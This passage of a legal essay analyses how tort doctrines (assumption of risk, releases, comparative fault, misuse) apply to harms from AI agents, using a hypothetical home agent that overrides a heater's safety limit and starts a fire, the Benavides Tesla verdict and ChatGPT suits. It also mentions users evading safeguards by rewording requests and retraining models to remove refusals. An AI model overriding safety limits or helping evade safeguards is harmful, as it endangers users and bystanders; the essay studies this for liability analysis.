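Courts cannot expect users to understand how a technology works, since most airline passengers could not explain how a plane works. Stein therefore separates understanding a technology from knowing its risks. A user can know that an overheated heater starts fires without knowing anything about neural networks. With AI, however, the user may lack both kinds of knowledge, and sometimes the developer does too. Stein describes a Tesla on Autopilot that crashed into a lorry because it failed to recognise the white vehicle against a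 bright sky. A driver who knew that Autopilot was imperfect would not have known about that weakness.

A general disclaimer also leaves the user unaware of the specific danger. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports on a man who alleges that dangerous and inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. He could have read a notice that chatbots make mistakes and still not have known whether this advice was wrong.

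Even a warning about the particular act has to state the harm. "This setting is not recommended" could mean only that the heater will wear out sooner. A good warning covers only the danger it describes, because courts often require the plaintiff to have known about the specific defect. In a Texas case that Stein cites, a fisherman knew boats, the stretch of water and the weather that day, but an appeals court held that this did not show he knew about the boat's design defect. A higher court later reversed the decision on other grounds. If an agent warns that running a heater five degrees over its limit could cause a fire, then misreads the sensor and runs it forty degrees over, the user's agreement does not extend to the danger of running it that hot.

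A confirmation click shows that the user made a choice, but not that he thought about it. In a case about a meat-slicing machine, an Illinois appeals court said that the defence requires a "considered choice", and that momentary inattention does not qualify. A user who has approved thirty harmless requests in an evening may approve the thirty-first without reading it. Either side could use the log as evidence. A click half a second after the warning suggests habit, but if the user first asked how likely a fire was, that would show he had understood the danger.

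Turning on autonomous mode is weaker evidence that a user accepted a danger than clicking on a specific warning. The user gives up the chance to stop individual steps, which a jury might think careless, but he does not learn what those steps will be. If a company argues that he agreed to bear the consequences whatever they were, it is claiming that he made a contract, and the Third Restatement requires the usual evidence that a contract exists.

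Even a warning that the user understood may not reduce what the company owes by much. Stein describes an electrician at a robotics plant who put his ladder too close to a robot that was under repair. Workers told him to move it, but he refused, and the robot knocked the ladder over. A jury awarded him more than $3.5 million and put his share of the fault at only 2 per cent, largely because the supervisor on that shift had almost no training with robots. In another of her cases, a federal appeals court gave nothing to a worker who admitted knowing that he could be hurt and, unlike the electrician, had bypassed every safety precaution.

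The Third Restatement's rules on product liability partly explain this reluctance to rely on warnings. If a maker can reasonably design a danger out of a product, it must do so instead of giving a warning that leaves a significant risk. Users may never see a warning, and those who do may be inattentive or lack the motivation to follow it.

### A better test, or no defence at all

Stein would keep assumption of risk for AI but borrow two rules from informed consent, the doctrine under which doctors must tell patients about the risks of a treatment. First, companies would have to disclose more before they could use the defence, which would give them a reason to explain their products. Second, courts would still ask what an experienced user actually knew about the risks, but they would hold a user with no special experience to what a reasonable person would have known. Otherwise, Stein argues,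 people could enjoy a new technology while staying ignorant of risks that everyone else understands.

The second change seems harder to defend. Someone who should have known about a danger but didn't has been careless, and comparative fault already reduces his damages for that. Stein's test could take away the whole award. It would bring back part of the old rule of contributory negligence for inexperienced users, who are least able to judge the risk.

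Her disclosure rule is more promising, although she admits that few people read the manuals and terms that come with their devices. Unlike a manual, an AI agent can explain the danger when the user is deciding and answer questions, as a doctor does. Doctors must also describe reasonable alternatives to the treatment. Stein notes that ordinary sellers have no such duty, partly because forcing them to advertise a competitor's products would make little sense. But an agent could describe a safer way to do the same job without mentioning a competitor. That would also produce the evidence Simons's theory needs, that the user saw the safer option before choosing.

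There is some precedent for treating a person's choice to take a risk as decisive on liability. In *Schneider v. Revici* (1987), a federal appeals court held that a jury could find that a cancer patient had assumed the risk by choosing an unconventional treatment when a conventional one was available.

Chamberlain (2026), in *Risks Not Assumed*, argues that assumption of risk should never be a defence for AI harms. He says that modern AI is so new that many people are not fully aware of its dangers, and that these harms fit neither the defence's purposes nor its established limits. He warns that applying it anyway would revive the harmful doctrine that courts have spent decades narrowing. He doesn't want to stop AI development or leave companies with no way to limit their liability, but he thinks they should build their products thoughtfully and reasonably or face the consequences.

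Chamberlain's argument is convincing for ordinary users who encounter ordinary failures. It is less convincing for the rider who wanted the electric bike to go dangerously fast, because the novelty of AI did not hide that danger from him. Stein and Simons can address his case directly, whereas Chamberlain's rule would have to leave it to comparative fault, under which a jury could still make him bear most of the loss. That may be acceptable for the sake of a simple rule, because few users are like the rider and a company's lawyer could easily try to make others look like him.

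### Releases in the terms of use

A release avoids most of these arguments about knowledge. Simons gives the example of a health club member who signs away the right to sue for negligence and is then hurt by something she knew nothing about. Courts are most willing to enforce releases for optional recreation, and have upheld them for an overnight camping trip and for cheerleading.

Courts are least willing to enforce liability releases where people need the service. Releases often fail against employees, tenants and medical patients, and companies with public duties, such as utilities and common carriers, generally cannot contract out of those duties. Courts are also less likely to enforce a release that covers reckless or intentional conduct. Louisiana, Montana and Virginia do not allow liability releases, according to a survey that Stein cites. Some recent American bills would void releases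 for AI products.

A home-control agent is probably more like a health club than a hospital, because people can heat a workshop without one. The comparison might not hold for an agent that manages someone's medication, or if agents became so common that people could not easily live without them.

A release can also fail because of its wording. Some courts require the word "negligence" to appear. A Florida appeals court refused to enforce a release used by a university's athletics association because the document first implied that the football programme would follow proper rules and techniques, then required players to give up their claims. A deployer that advertises its safeguards and then disclaims all responsibility might have the same problem. Stein doubts that Tesla's warranty would stop every lawsuit, although it purports to limit damages even for gross negligence. The warranty does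 not expressly mention strict liability, and a court might find such a broad limit contrary to public policy.

Minors can usually back out of contracts they make themselves, and courts disagree about releases that parents sign for them. Massachusetts's highest court enforced the release that the cheerleader's father had signed for her. A Florida court refused to enforce a water-ski park's release for an injury to a minor.

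OpenAI has relied on its terms of use in defending a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, who killed himself at sixteen. His family sued the company for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI cited a limit on its liability and a term under which people use ChatGPT "at your sole risk". OpenAI also said that its terms bar users under eighteen, that Adam had shown signs of risk for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer replied, in a statement quoted by Carrier Management (2025), that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

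The "sole risk" term looks like a weak defence when the user was sixteen. Consent may not matter if a court decides that OpenAI had a duty to protect users from harming themselves. Simons notes that when a defendant has that kind of duty, as a nurse does towards some patients, courts often disregard the victim's fault and consent. An appeals court may not rule on this for some time. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, reported that several suits over minors' deaths linked to Character.AI's chatbots were likely to settle.

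### Testing the three versions of the workshop fire

In version A the man ordered the agent to override the heater's limit. He would argue that a careful deployer would have sold an agent that could not override it. The companies would reply that he did not want that product, because it would have refused his order. He would answer that he wanted a warm workshop, and that an agent that started the heater at midnight and stayed within the limit would have suited him better.

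Both sides describe a safe option that he might have had, and full preference depends on which description the court accepts. The companies' description is more convincing if the heater could not reach 25 degrees within its limit and he knew it. Their case is weakest on whether he knew of the danger. People often override limits without knowing what the limits are for, and unless he knew that this one prevented fires, he did not accept the risk of a fire.

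In Version B, the companies can hardly argue that the user consented to the danger. His "whatever it takes" is as broad as a release, but it isn't a contract term and doesn't mention any danger. The companies would need other evidence to prove he knew both that the heater could not hold 25 degrees safely and that the agent could override the limit. If they proved this, his failure to mention the limit would look careless, which is the weak point in his case, but it still would not show that he preferred an unsafe method to a safe one.

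In version C the companies can more easily prove that the user knew of the danger, because the warning named fire. They have more trouble proving that he preferred to face it. His consent was weak in Feinberg's sense because the agent asked him for it, and the only alternative it gave him was a cold workshop. His choice therefore shows only that he preferred facing the danger to staying away, which Simons thinks proves too little.

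The companies would have a stronger defense if the agent had told him that it could reach 20 degrees safely or 25 with a risk of fire, and he had chosen 25. He would then have known the danger and turned down a safe option. He could still argue, like the worker who removes a guard, that a careful deployer would never have offered him the dangerous option. A court that agreed would probably divide the loss between him and the companies instead of dismissing his claim.

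## How comparative fault divides the loss

A jury must decide who is liable for a loss before dividing it. In the workshop fire, it would ask whether the deployer and the developer were each liable and whether the man had been careless.

When both sides are at fault, the jury assigns each responsible party a percentage of the fault, and the percentages add up to 100. The judge then applies the state's rules to those figures. Most states bar the claim if the injured person's own percentage is too high. If the claim is allowed, a payment rule determines how much of the award he can collect from each defendant.

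### Setting the percentages

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, in its volume on apportionment, gives jurors two factors to consider when dividing responsibility. The first is the nature of each person's risky conduct, including whether the person knew about the risk, was indifferent to it or meant to cause the harm. The second is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm. The volume uses "responsibility" instead of "fault" because a party can be liable without being careless.

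In version C of the fire, the agent had warned the man about fire, so he knew the risk, and that raises his share. In version B, the agent had told him nothing about the override, so a jury might give him a small share or none. The causal factor is harder to apply. The man confirmed moments before the agent overrode the limit, while the developer had finished its work on the model months earlier. But a locked temperature limit would have prevented the fire, which ties both companies closely to the harm. The Restatement has no formula for converting these factors into percentages.

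Suppose a jury hears version C and assigns 50 per cent of the fault to the man, 20 per cent to the deployer and 30 per cent to the developer. It could choose different figures for the neighbour's claim, since someone can be more careless about the house next door than about his own workshop. This example uses the same figures for both claims to keep the arithmetic simple.

### The man's own claim

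The state where the man lives determines how much of his $40,000 he recovers. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a chart the law firm last updated in June 2026, sorts the states into five groups. The table also shows what he would receive if the jury had set his share of the fault one percentage point lower or higher.

| Rule | Where it applies | His share is 49% | 50% | 51% |
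|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault: no bar | 10 states, including California | $20,400 | $20,000 | $19,600 |
| Modified: a share above 50% bars him | 25 states, including Texas and Florida | $20,400 | $20,000 | Nothing |
| Modified: a share of 50% or more bars him | 10 states, including Colorado and Georgia | $20,400 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Slight/gross: he recovers only if his negligence was slight | South Dakota | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
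| Contributory negligence: any fault bars him | Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Where he recovers $20,000, the deployer's part of it is $8,000 and the developer's is $12,000.

Fewer states now use the pure rule. Florida dropped it for most negligence suits filed after 24 March 2023, and Louisiana dropped it for accidents from the start of 2026. New York still generally uses it, but in May 2026 the state began to bar many people hurt in motor accidents from recovering damages if they were mostly to blame.

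Some states' rules would change the man's result. In Michigan, a person whose share is above 50 per cent loses only his claim for non-economic harm, such as pain. The man's loss is all property damage, so even at 51 per cent he would receive $19,600 there. Minnesota compares the injured person's share with each defendant's share separately. The man's 50 per cent is larger than the deployer's 20 and the developer's 30, so he would get nothing, although Minnesota is among the 25 states in the second row. He would get $20,000 if one company had built and sold the whole system and had a 50 per cent share, so a user in Minnesota can lose his claim because two companies supplied the product instead of one.

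Indiana still applies contributory negligence to claims against government bodies. If a city's AI assistant misled a resident into an accident, the resident could lose his whole claim for being 1 per cent at fault.

### The neighbour's claim when the user cannot pay

The neighbour did nothing wrong, so no bar stops him from recovering his $100,000, but he still has to collect it. CLM, an association for people who manage insurance claims, describes three basic payment rules in the United States: pure several liability, joint and several liability, and modified versions that mix the two.

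Under several liability, the man owes $50,000, the deployer $20,000 and the developer $30,000. If the man has no money or insurance, the neighbour collects $50,000 from the companies and bears the other half of the loss.

Under joint and several liability, the injured party can demand the whole $100,000 from any of the three, and would probably choose the developer because it is the richest. The developer can then seek contribution, which lets a party that has paid more than its share recover the excess from the others. It would claim $50,000 from the user and $20,000 from the deployer. If the user is insolvent, the two companies divide his $50,000 in proportion to their own shares, 20 to 30, so the deployer owes another $20,000 and the developer another $30,000.

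| Payment rule | Man pays | Deployer pays | Developer pays | Neighbour receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several, everyone solvent | $50,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| Several, man insolvent | Nothing | $20,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Joint and several, everyone solvent, after contribution | $50,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint and several, man insolvent, after contribution | Nothing | $40,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 |

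The choice of rule determines who bears the risk that one of the liable parties can't pay. If all of them can pay, each pays the same amount in the end whichever rule applies, and the only difference is in how much trouble it is to collect the money.

Under the modified rules, the companies may or may not have to cover the man's half. The American Tort Reform Association's *Joint and Several Liability*, a list of statutes from a group that lobbies to limit lawsuits, shows that Texas has ended joint liability for defendants less than 51 per cent at fault. Both companies in the example fall below that level, so a neighbour in Texas could not collect the man's half from them. In Connecticut each defendant initially owes only its own share but, as Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer note, a court may divide an uncollectable share among the remaining defendants. California makes defendants jointly liable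 for economic losses, such as the cost of rebuilding, but since 1986 each has paid only its own share of the damages for pain and distress.

Opponents of joint liability say it punishes whichever defendant has money. A witness before the Pennsylvania General Assembly (2011) complained that a defendant 1 per cent at fault might have to pay the entire award, and argued that the rule lost its justification once juries could assign percentages. The California Supreme Court had rejected that argument about percentages in 1978, in *American Motorcycle Association v. Superior Court*, reasoning that a percentage compares the parties' blame but does not divide the injury. In the example, the developer's share of the fault is 30 per cent, but it helped to cause the whole fire if its carelessness was a necessary part of what happened.

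California's reasoning about causation seems right, but it does not show that a developer should insure its customers' debts. The better argument for joint liability is that someone has to bear the missing $50,000, and the neighbour is the only one of the four who did nothing wrong. This problem will come up often with AI agents, because an ordinary person can now cause a loss far larger than his savings with a single instruction.

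A user may also be impossible to find. The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 431* (2025) keeps a rule that the jury must assign fault to everyone who contributed to a loss, including people who are insolvent, unidentified or not parties to the lawsuit. Suppose an agent damages a stranger's business on the orders of an anonymous account holder. The companies could ask the jury to assign most of the fault to the account holder, who would not be in court to respond. Where liability is several, the stranger could not recover the account holder's share from the companies.

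### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In 2025 a Florida jury divided responsibility between a driver who had misused an automated system and the company that made it. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked SUV that Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside. She died, and he was severely injured.

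Autopilot could help steer and keep a set speed, but the driver had to supervise it. McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, as Tesla (2025) pointed out when it asked the judge to set the verdict aside. The company argued that he alone caused the crash and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented it. McGee admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention.

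The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have expected drivers to stop paying attention. They said the car lacked a block on using Autopilot on roads like that one, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside its lane. They also said the warnings were inadequate. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), they argued that exaggerated claims about Autopilot had encouraged drivers like McGee to be inattentive. The jury found that a defect in the car and McGee's negligence were both legal causes of the harm.

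The jury put 67 per cent of the responsibility on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla, as Marquette University Law School (2025) reports. Tesla was the only defendant at the trial. According to *Tesla challenges $243 million verdict in Autopilot death trial*, the victims had sued McGee separately and settled with him. The jury set total compensatory damages at $129 million. Because Florida uses several liability, Tesla owed only its 33 per cent, or $42.57 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which go beyond compensation and are meant to punish the defendant.

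McGee's share of the fault reduced Tesla's compensatory damages by about $86 million, but with the punitive award the company still owes $243 million, nearly twice the total compensatory loss. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had rejected an offer to settle for $60 million.

In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July several business groups filed briefs supporting the company. So did Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia. The attorneys general want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

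Part of the appeal concerns how a user's share of the fault affects punitive damages. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensatory damages. Judge Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million, which would allow $387 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the right base is Tesla's $42.57 million share, which would limit the award to $127.71 million. In the brief's example, a company 1 per cent responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages if the cap were based on the full loss. That is a fair objection, but the other side can reply that the driver's carelessness doesn't make the company's conduct any less dangerous, and that the whole loss is a better measure of the danger.

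The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) goes further and argues that Tesla should pay no punitive damages, partly because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But a percentage of fault only compares the parties with each other, so a company that behaved badly enough to justify punitive damages can still have the smaller share if the driver behaved worse. Tesla has a stronger argument in *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), where a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash because the system had met industry standards and Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers not to misuse it.

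The victims in *Benavides* were bystanders, so their own fault was not an issue. If McGee had been injured and had sued Tesla with the same 67 per cent share of the fault, he would have recovered a third of his loss under Florida's old pure rule but nothing under the present one.

For AI agents, the verdict mainly shows how a jury may divide responsibility when the user was very careless. McGee was pressing the accelerator and not watching the road, yet the jury still assigned a third of the responsibility to the maker. A user who gave an agent a sensible goal and left it running overnight should bear much less than 67 per cent. But this is one verdict, and the Eleventh Circuit may yet reverse it.

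### Weighing carelessness against a defect

The *Benavides* jury compared a person's conduct with a fault in a product, which judges once doubted anyone could do. California's supreme court considered the question in *Daly v. General Motors Corp.* (1978). Kirk Daly's Opel hit a metal divider on a Los Angeles freeway. The impact threw him out through the driver's door, and he died. His family blamed a defective door latch. General Motors presented evidence that he had been drinking, had not locked the door and was not wearing a seat belt, and the jury found for the company.

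The court reversed that judgment because jurors might have treated his conduct as a complete defense. But it held that they could reduce a plaintiff's award for his own carelessness, even though the maker of a defective product is strictly liable. Justice Bernard Jefferson disagreed because he thought jurors would only be guessing. Strict liability doesn't require proof that the manufacturer was careless, so they would have nothing to weigh the driver's carelessness against. Justice Stanley Mosk also disagreed. He thought the court was bringing negligence back into a field from which it had deliberately removed it, where the question was supposed to be whether the product was safe.

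The majority accepted that the comparison was not perfectly logical but trusted juries to make it fairly. Injured people would still not have to prove that the manufacturer had been careless, and sparing them that proof had been the purpose of strict liability. A practical argument for the result is that if juries could compare fault only in negligence cases, a careless manufacturer could use the driver's drinking to reduce the damages it owed, while a careful one could not.

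Jefferson's objection is weaker in most AI cases, because the test for a design defect is usually whether the maker's choices were reasonable. In the workshop fire, a jury would compare the man's decision to confirm with the companies' decision to leave the limit open to the agent, and both decisions concern the same risk. His objection would be harder to answer if a well-designed system had malfunctioned once for no reason anyone could find.

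The American Law Institute's *Third Restatement § 17*, from its volume on product liability, broadly follows *Daly* but reduces an award only if the plaintiff fell below the ordinary standard of care. People generally have no reason to expect a defect in a new product, so failing to look for one is not usually careless. By the same reasoning, a user who doesn't check every step of an agent's work is not necessarily careless, though he is if he notices a sign of danger and ignores it. Not every state compares fault in product cases, and Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer warn that some apply their comparative rules only to negligence claims.

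### Users who mean to cause harm

Suppose the man hates his neighbour and orders the agent to overheat the heater so that the fire will spread. The companies might escape liability because of this misuse. If they don't, a jury that compares his malice with their carelessness could easily put 95 per cent of the fault on him. Under several liability, the neighbour would then collect $5,000 from the companies and have to pursue the man for the rest.

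Florida's supreme court rejected this kind of comparison in *Merrill Crossings Associates v. McDonald* (1997). A gunman had shot a man in a Wal-Mart car park, and the victim sued Wal-Mart and the owner of the shopping centre for poor security. The court kept the gunman off the verdict form. It held that careless defendants should not be able to reduce what they owe by pointing to the crime their carelessness had made likely.

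A California appeals court took the opposite view in *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), where a man had attacked a customer outside a bar. The jury assigned 75 per cent of the fault to the attacker, 20 per cent to the bar and 5 per cent to the victim, and the court limited what the bar owed for pain and suffering to its 20 per cent share. On this view, it would be strange for a careless bar to pay more because the other wrongdoer was a criminal than if he had only been careless.

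The Restatement on apportionment offers a compromise that addresses both courts' concerns. The jury assigns the deliberate wrongdoer a percentage of fault, but a defendant that had a duty to protect the victim from that specific kind of attack must also cover the wrongdoer's share. The neighbour could then collect the arsonist's share from the companies even if the arsonist is insolvent, and the companies could seek contribution from him. The rule would apply only if the companies owed the neighbour a duty to guard against arson by their customers, and a court might well find that they had no such duty.

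Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) criticise the Third Restatement's volume on physical harm for treating a defendant's responsibility for someone else's later wrong partly as a matter of dividing damages, and argue that the cases do not support this. Their criticism matters for AI developers because whether a company should answer at all for what a malicious customer does is a question about its duty, and a jury that assigns the company even 5 per cent of the responsibility has imposed liability.

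### Errors that the company had a duty to prevent

A company can have a duty to design for its customers' mistakes. If the company breaks that duty, it seems odd to let it pay less because of the mistake. New Jersey's highest court took this view in *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing Corp.* (1972), after a punch press without a guard crushed a young worker's hand. The manufacturer argued that he had been careless to put his hand in the press. The court did not allow this defence, because the purpose of a guard would have been to protect him from exactly that.

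When the court decided *Bexiga*, a careless worker in New Jersey could lose his whole claim. New Jersey has since adopted comparative fault, so counting a plaintiff's mistake need not destroy his claim, and the case for ignoring it is weaker. But in *Suter v. San Angelo Foundry* (1979), the same court still refused to count the carelessness of an employee whom a defective machine had injured during his assigned work. It reasoned that such a worker has no real choice about using the machine. That argument would help the man in his own workshop much less. In Florida, *D'Amario v. Ford Motor Co.* (2001) held that a carmaker sued over injuries that a defect had made worse could not reduce its liability by citing the fault that caused the original crash, but in 2011 the legislature told juries to consider the fault of everyone who had contributed to the accident.

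Sugarman thinks some cases call for a reduced award, while in others the defendant's conduct "merits taking full responsibility for the loss". The workshop fire could be either kind of case. If the man's only fault was to press "yes" out of habit, a safer design would have protected him from that error, and there is a good case for not counting it against him. If he read the warning, understood it and went to bed, he was much more careless than the design should have had to allow for, and a jury should be able to count that against him.

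Whether the man's confirmation counts as fault matters most in states that bar recovery at a set share of fault. Under the pure rule, counting it costs him $20,000. Where a 50 per cent share bars recovery, it costs him all $40,000, which leaves him in the same position as the worker in *Bexiga*.

### Whether anyone can predict the percentages

A bar also means that a small difference in judgment can cost a claimant a lot of money. Under the pure rule, each extra percentage point of fault costs the man $400. In a state that bars recovery above 50 per cent, going from 50 to 51 costs him $20,000. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, calls this a "knife-edge problem" in The Wall Street Journal's *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026). Supporters of a bar answer that at some point people are responsible for their own harm.

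Nobody can measure blame to within one percentage point, and jurors who know about the bar may choose their figure with it in mind. The 2025 Louisiana statute requires judges to explain the rule's effect to jurors, which makes a jury less likely to wipe out an award by accident. It may also lead jurors who feel sorry for the man to settle on 50 per cent, whatever they think of his conduct.

Past verdicts give little guidance on how a jury will divide fault. The electrician who refused to move his ladder away from a robot bore 2 per cent of the fault, and McGee bore 67 per cent. McGee's share was larger because he was speeding and not looking at the road, but a lawyer could not have worked out either figure in advance. Few cases reach a jury. *Fortune* noted that judges had dismissed many similar suits against Tesla or the company had settled them before trial. The size of the award is also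 uncertain. By Tesla's account, the plaintiffs asked for $54 million for Angulo's injuries and the jury set the damages at $70 million.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that hindsight skews jurors' judgment, because they know about the accident when they judge a design from years earlier, when safety features that now seem ordinary may have been new or unavailable. The Chamber considers this especially unfair to fast-moving industries, which may respond by leaving out helpful features, and would rather have engineers and regulators judge designs. Florida tries to address the problem by telling courts to judge a product by the state of the art when the company made it. AI developers face the same risk because a safeguard can go from research paper to standard practice between the accident and the trial.

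A company's marketing can still affect its share. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025), written before the *Benavides* verdict, suggested that jurors might be more willing to blame a system's designers if it is marketed as autonomous. It mentions a 2016 video in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. A deployer that advertises an agent as able to run unattended all night will find it hard to persuade a jury that the man should have stayed up to watch the heater.

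## When a user's misuse ends the developer's liability

A developer would rather escape liability altogether than pay a percentage of the loss, and it usually tries to by arguing that the user's instruction was the real cause of the harm. It can argue this under two doctrines, product misuse and superseding cause. The outcome under both depends mostly on what the developer should have expected its users to do.

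### Unforeseeable uses and later acts

Misuse defeats a claim when someone uses a product in a way that its maker neither intended nor could reasonably have foreseen. The Third Restatement gives the example of a student who climbs onto the top bar of a chair's back to reach a high shelf and falls when the chair tips over. The maker did not have to build a chair that would stay upright under him. The maker would have a weaker case if he had only stood on the seat, because people often do that.

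Most of the private suits over ChatGPT are in California, where the standard jury instruction makes the misuse defence hard to prove. The company that made the product must show that the misuse was so "highly extraordinary" that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that the misuse should therefore count as the only cause of the harm.

If the misuse was foreseeable, the maker should have accounted for it in the design, and the user's carelessness affects only his percentage share of the liability. In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), a driver who had been drinking took a Mercury Cougar to more than 100 miles an hour, and a tyre that was unsafe at that speed failed. A federal appeals court still held Ford liable for not warning about the tyres. Ford had sold a powerful car that appealed to young drivers, and should have expected some of them to speed.

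The doctrine of superseding cause covers later acts by anyone, including people who never used the product. Courts consider how extraordinary the act was, whether it was independent of the defendant's wrong, and whether it led to a different kind of harm from the one that made the defendant's conduct careless. A defendant that encouraged the act is unlikely to escape liability this way. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered money to the first listener to find its travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers raced each other to reach him, and one forced another car on to the central divider, where it overturned and killed the driver. California's supreme court upheld the station's liability because the contest had made reckless driving likely.

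Georgia's supreme court applied similar reasoning to software in *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022). Snapchat had a filter that displayed the user's speed over a photo or video. According to the lawsuit, a driver was using it at more than 100 miles an hour when she hit Wentworth Maynard's car. The court held that a customer's deliberate and dangerous misuse of a product did not by itself exempt the company from its duty to design the product carefully. It did not decide whether the filter was defective or had caused the crash.

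Maynard was a bystander, like the neighbour in the workshop fire. In version A of that fire, where the man ordered the agent to override the heater's limit, the companies could not easily call his order extraordinary. People override limits because they are cold or in a hurry, and the limit exists to prevent fires. The companies would have a better argument if he had meant to burn down his neighbour's house. Even then, the neighbour could reply that the same lock would have stopped either order.

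### Refusing, warning and asking for confirmation

To win a design-defect claim under the Third Restatement, the neighbour must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. He does not have to build a prototype, but a jury would consider how the alternative would affect the product's cost and usefulness, and whether it would create new dangers.

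The agent could have refused to exceed the limit, warned about the fire risk while carrying on, or stopped to ask for confirmation. To illustrate how a jury might compare these designs, suppose users give the agent 10,000 orders a year to exceed a heater's limit. Most of these orders have a harmless reason, such as a thermostat that reads five degrees too high. Ten would each cause a $140,000 fire, as bad as the one in the workshop.

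Suppose also that a warning prevents two of the fires at no cost. A confirmation step prevents six and takes 50 cents' worth of each user's time. Refusal prevents all ten, but costs each of the other 9,990 users $20 in inconvenience.

| Design | Fires prevented | Loss avoided | Cost to users | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 2 | $280,000 | Nothing | $280,000 |
| Confirmation | 6 | $840,000 | $5,000 | $835,000 |
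| Refusal | 10 | $1,400,000 | $199,800 | $1,200,200 |

On these figures, refusal is the best design, and a company that offered only a confirmation step would have trouble defending that choice. But if each needless refusal cost the user $100, refusal would save only $401,000 and confirmation would be better. The two designs save the same amount when a needless refusal costs about $57. So the dispute would largely be about how much users lose when the agent refuses a harmless request. A company can estimate some of this loss from its own logs. The neighbour's lawyer would also look for a cheaper option, such as an agent that offers to start heating earlier and stays within the limit.

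Refusal can do far more harm in a general chatbot. One that refused every conversation about suicide would turn away novelists, worried parents and people who badly need to talk. Plaintiffs therefore tend to propose narrower changes, such as checking ages or ending a conversation when the danger becomes clear. Age checks take away some of adults' privacy, and a system that ends conversations will sometimes cut off the wrong person, but neither measure bars everyone from discussing suicide.

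Some states let a plaintiff prove a design defect without proving an alternative design. In California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff can show either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that its design caused his injury. In the second case, the maker then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Florida's supreme court declined to require an alternative design in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015). Plaintiffs in both states still have good reason to offer one, because jurors will want to know what the company should have done instead.

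### Obvious dangers and altered products

Developers may also argue that the danger was obvious to the user. New York's highest court once barred design claims when the danger was obvious, but it abandoned that rule in *Micallef v. Miehle Co.* (1976), a case about a worker whose hand was caught in a printing press. Most courts now treat obviousness as one factor in deciding whether a design is defective. A manufacturer need not warn people that a knife is sharp, but it may still have to put a guard on a machine with a visible blade.

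This helps an AI company most when the instruction itself describes the danger, as when the rider asks an assistant to make his electric bike go faster than its limit. An order to "override the limit" does not describe the danger. The danger is also not obvious to the neighbour, who doesn't know about the order.

A manufacturer has a stronger defence if someone changed the product after it was sold. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a young worker's hand went through it. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, even though it had reason to know what its customer was doing. But in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), where a supermarket had removed the guard from a meat grinder, the same court held that a manufacturer that is not liable for the design may still have to warn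 users about a modification it can foresee.

Courts will have to decide what counts as modifying an AI system. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A person who retrains one to remove its refusals has changed the product, much as the employer in *Robinson* did. A deployer that chooses from settings the developer provides is only using the product. A user who gets past a safeguard by rewording his request has not changed the product either, so his conduct counts as misuse. Developers routinely test for this kind of evasion before release, so they would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. But they only have to make safeguards reasonably hard to evade, and they would have a much better defence if a user had worked for days to get around a good one.

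### Naive and malicious users

*Operational Agency* describes a user who asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot sets up other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user can say that he made a lawful, general request and never asked for the copying, while the developer can say that it built a general-purpose tool.

The article proposes treating the system's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. A court would infer intent from the goals the system pursued, foresight from the consequences it predicted, and care from its safeguards. It would then work out how the developer, the deployer, the user and the software each contributed to the harm. If the user was naive, this analysis mainly implicates the companies. A malicious prompt makes the user more culpable and can sometimes be a superseding cause, but the article would still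 leave the developer with some liability, because weak safeguards are evidence of carelessness whoever typed the request.

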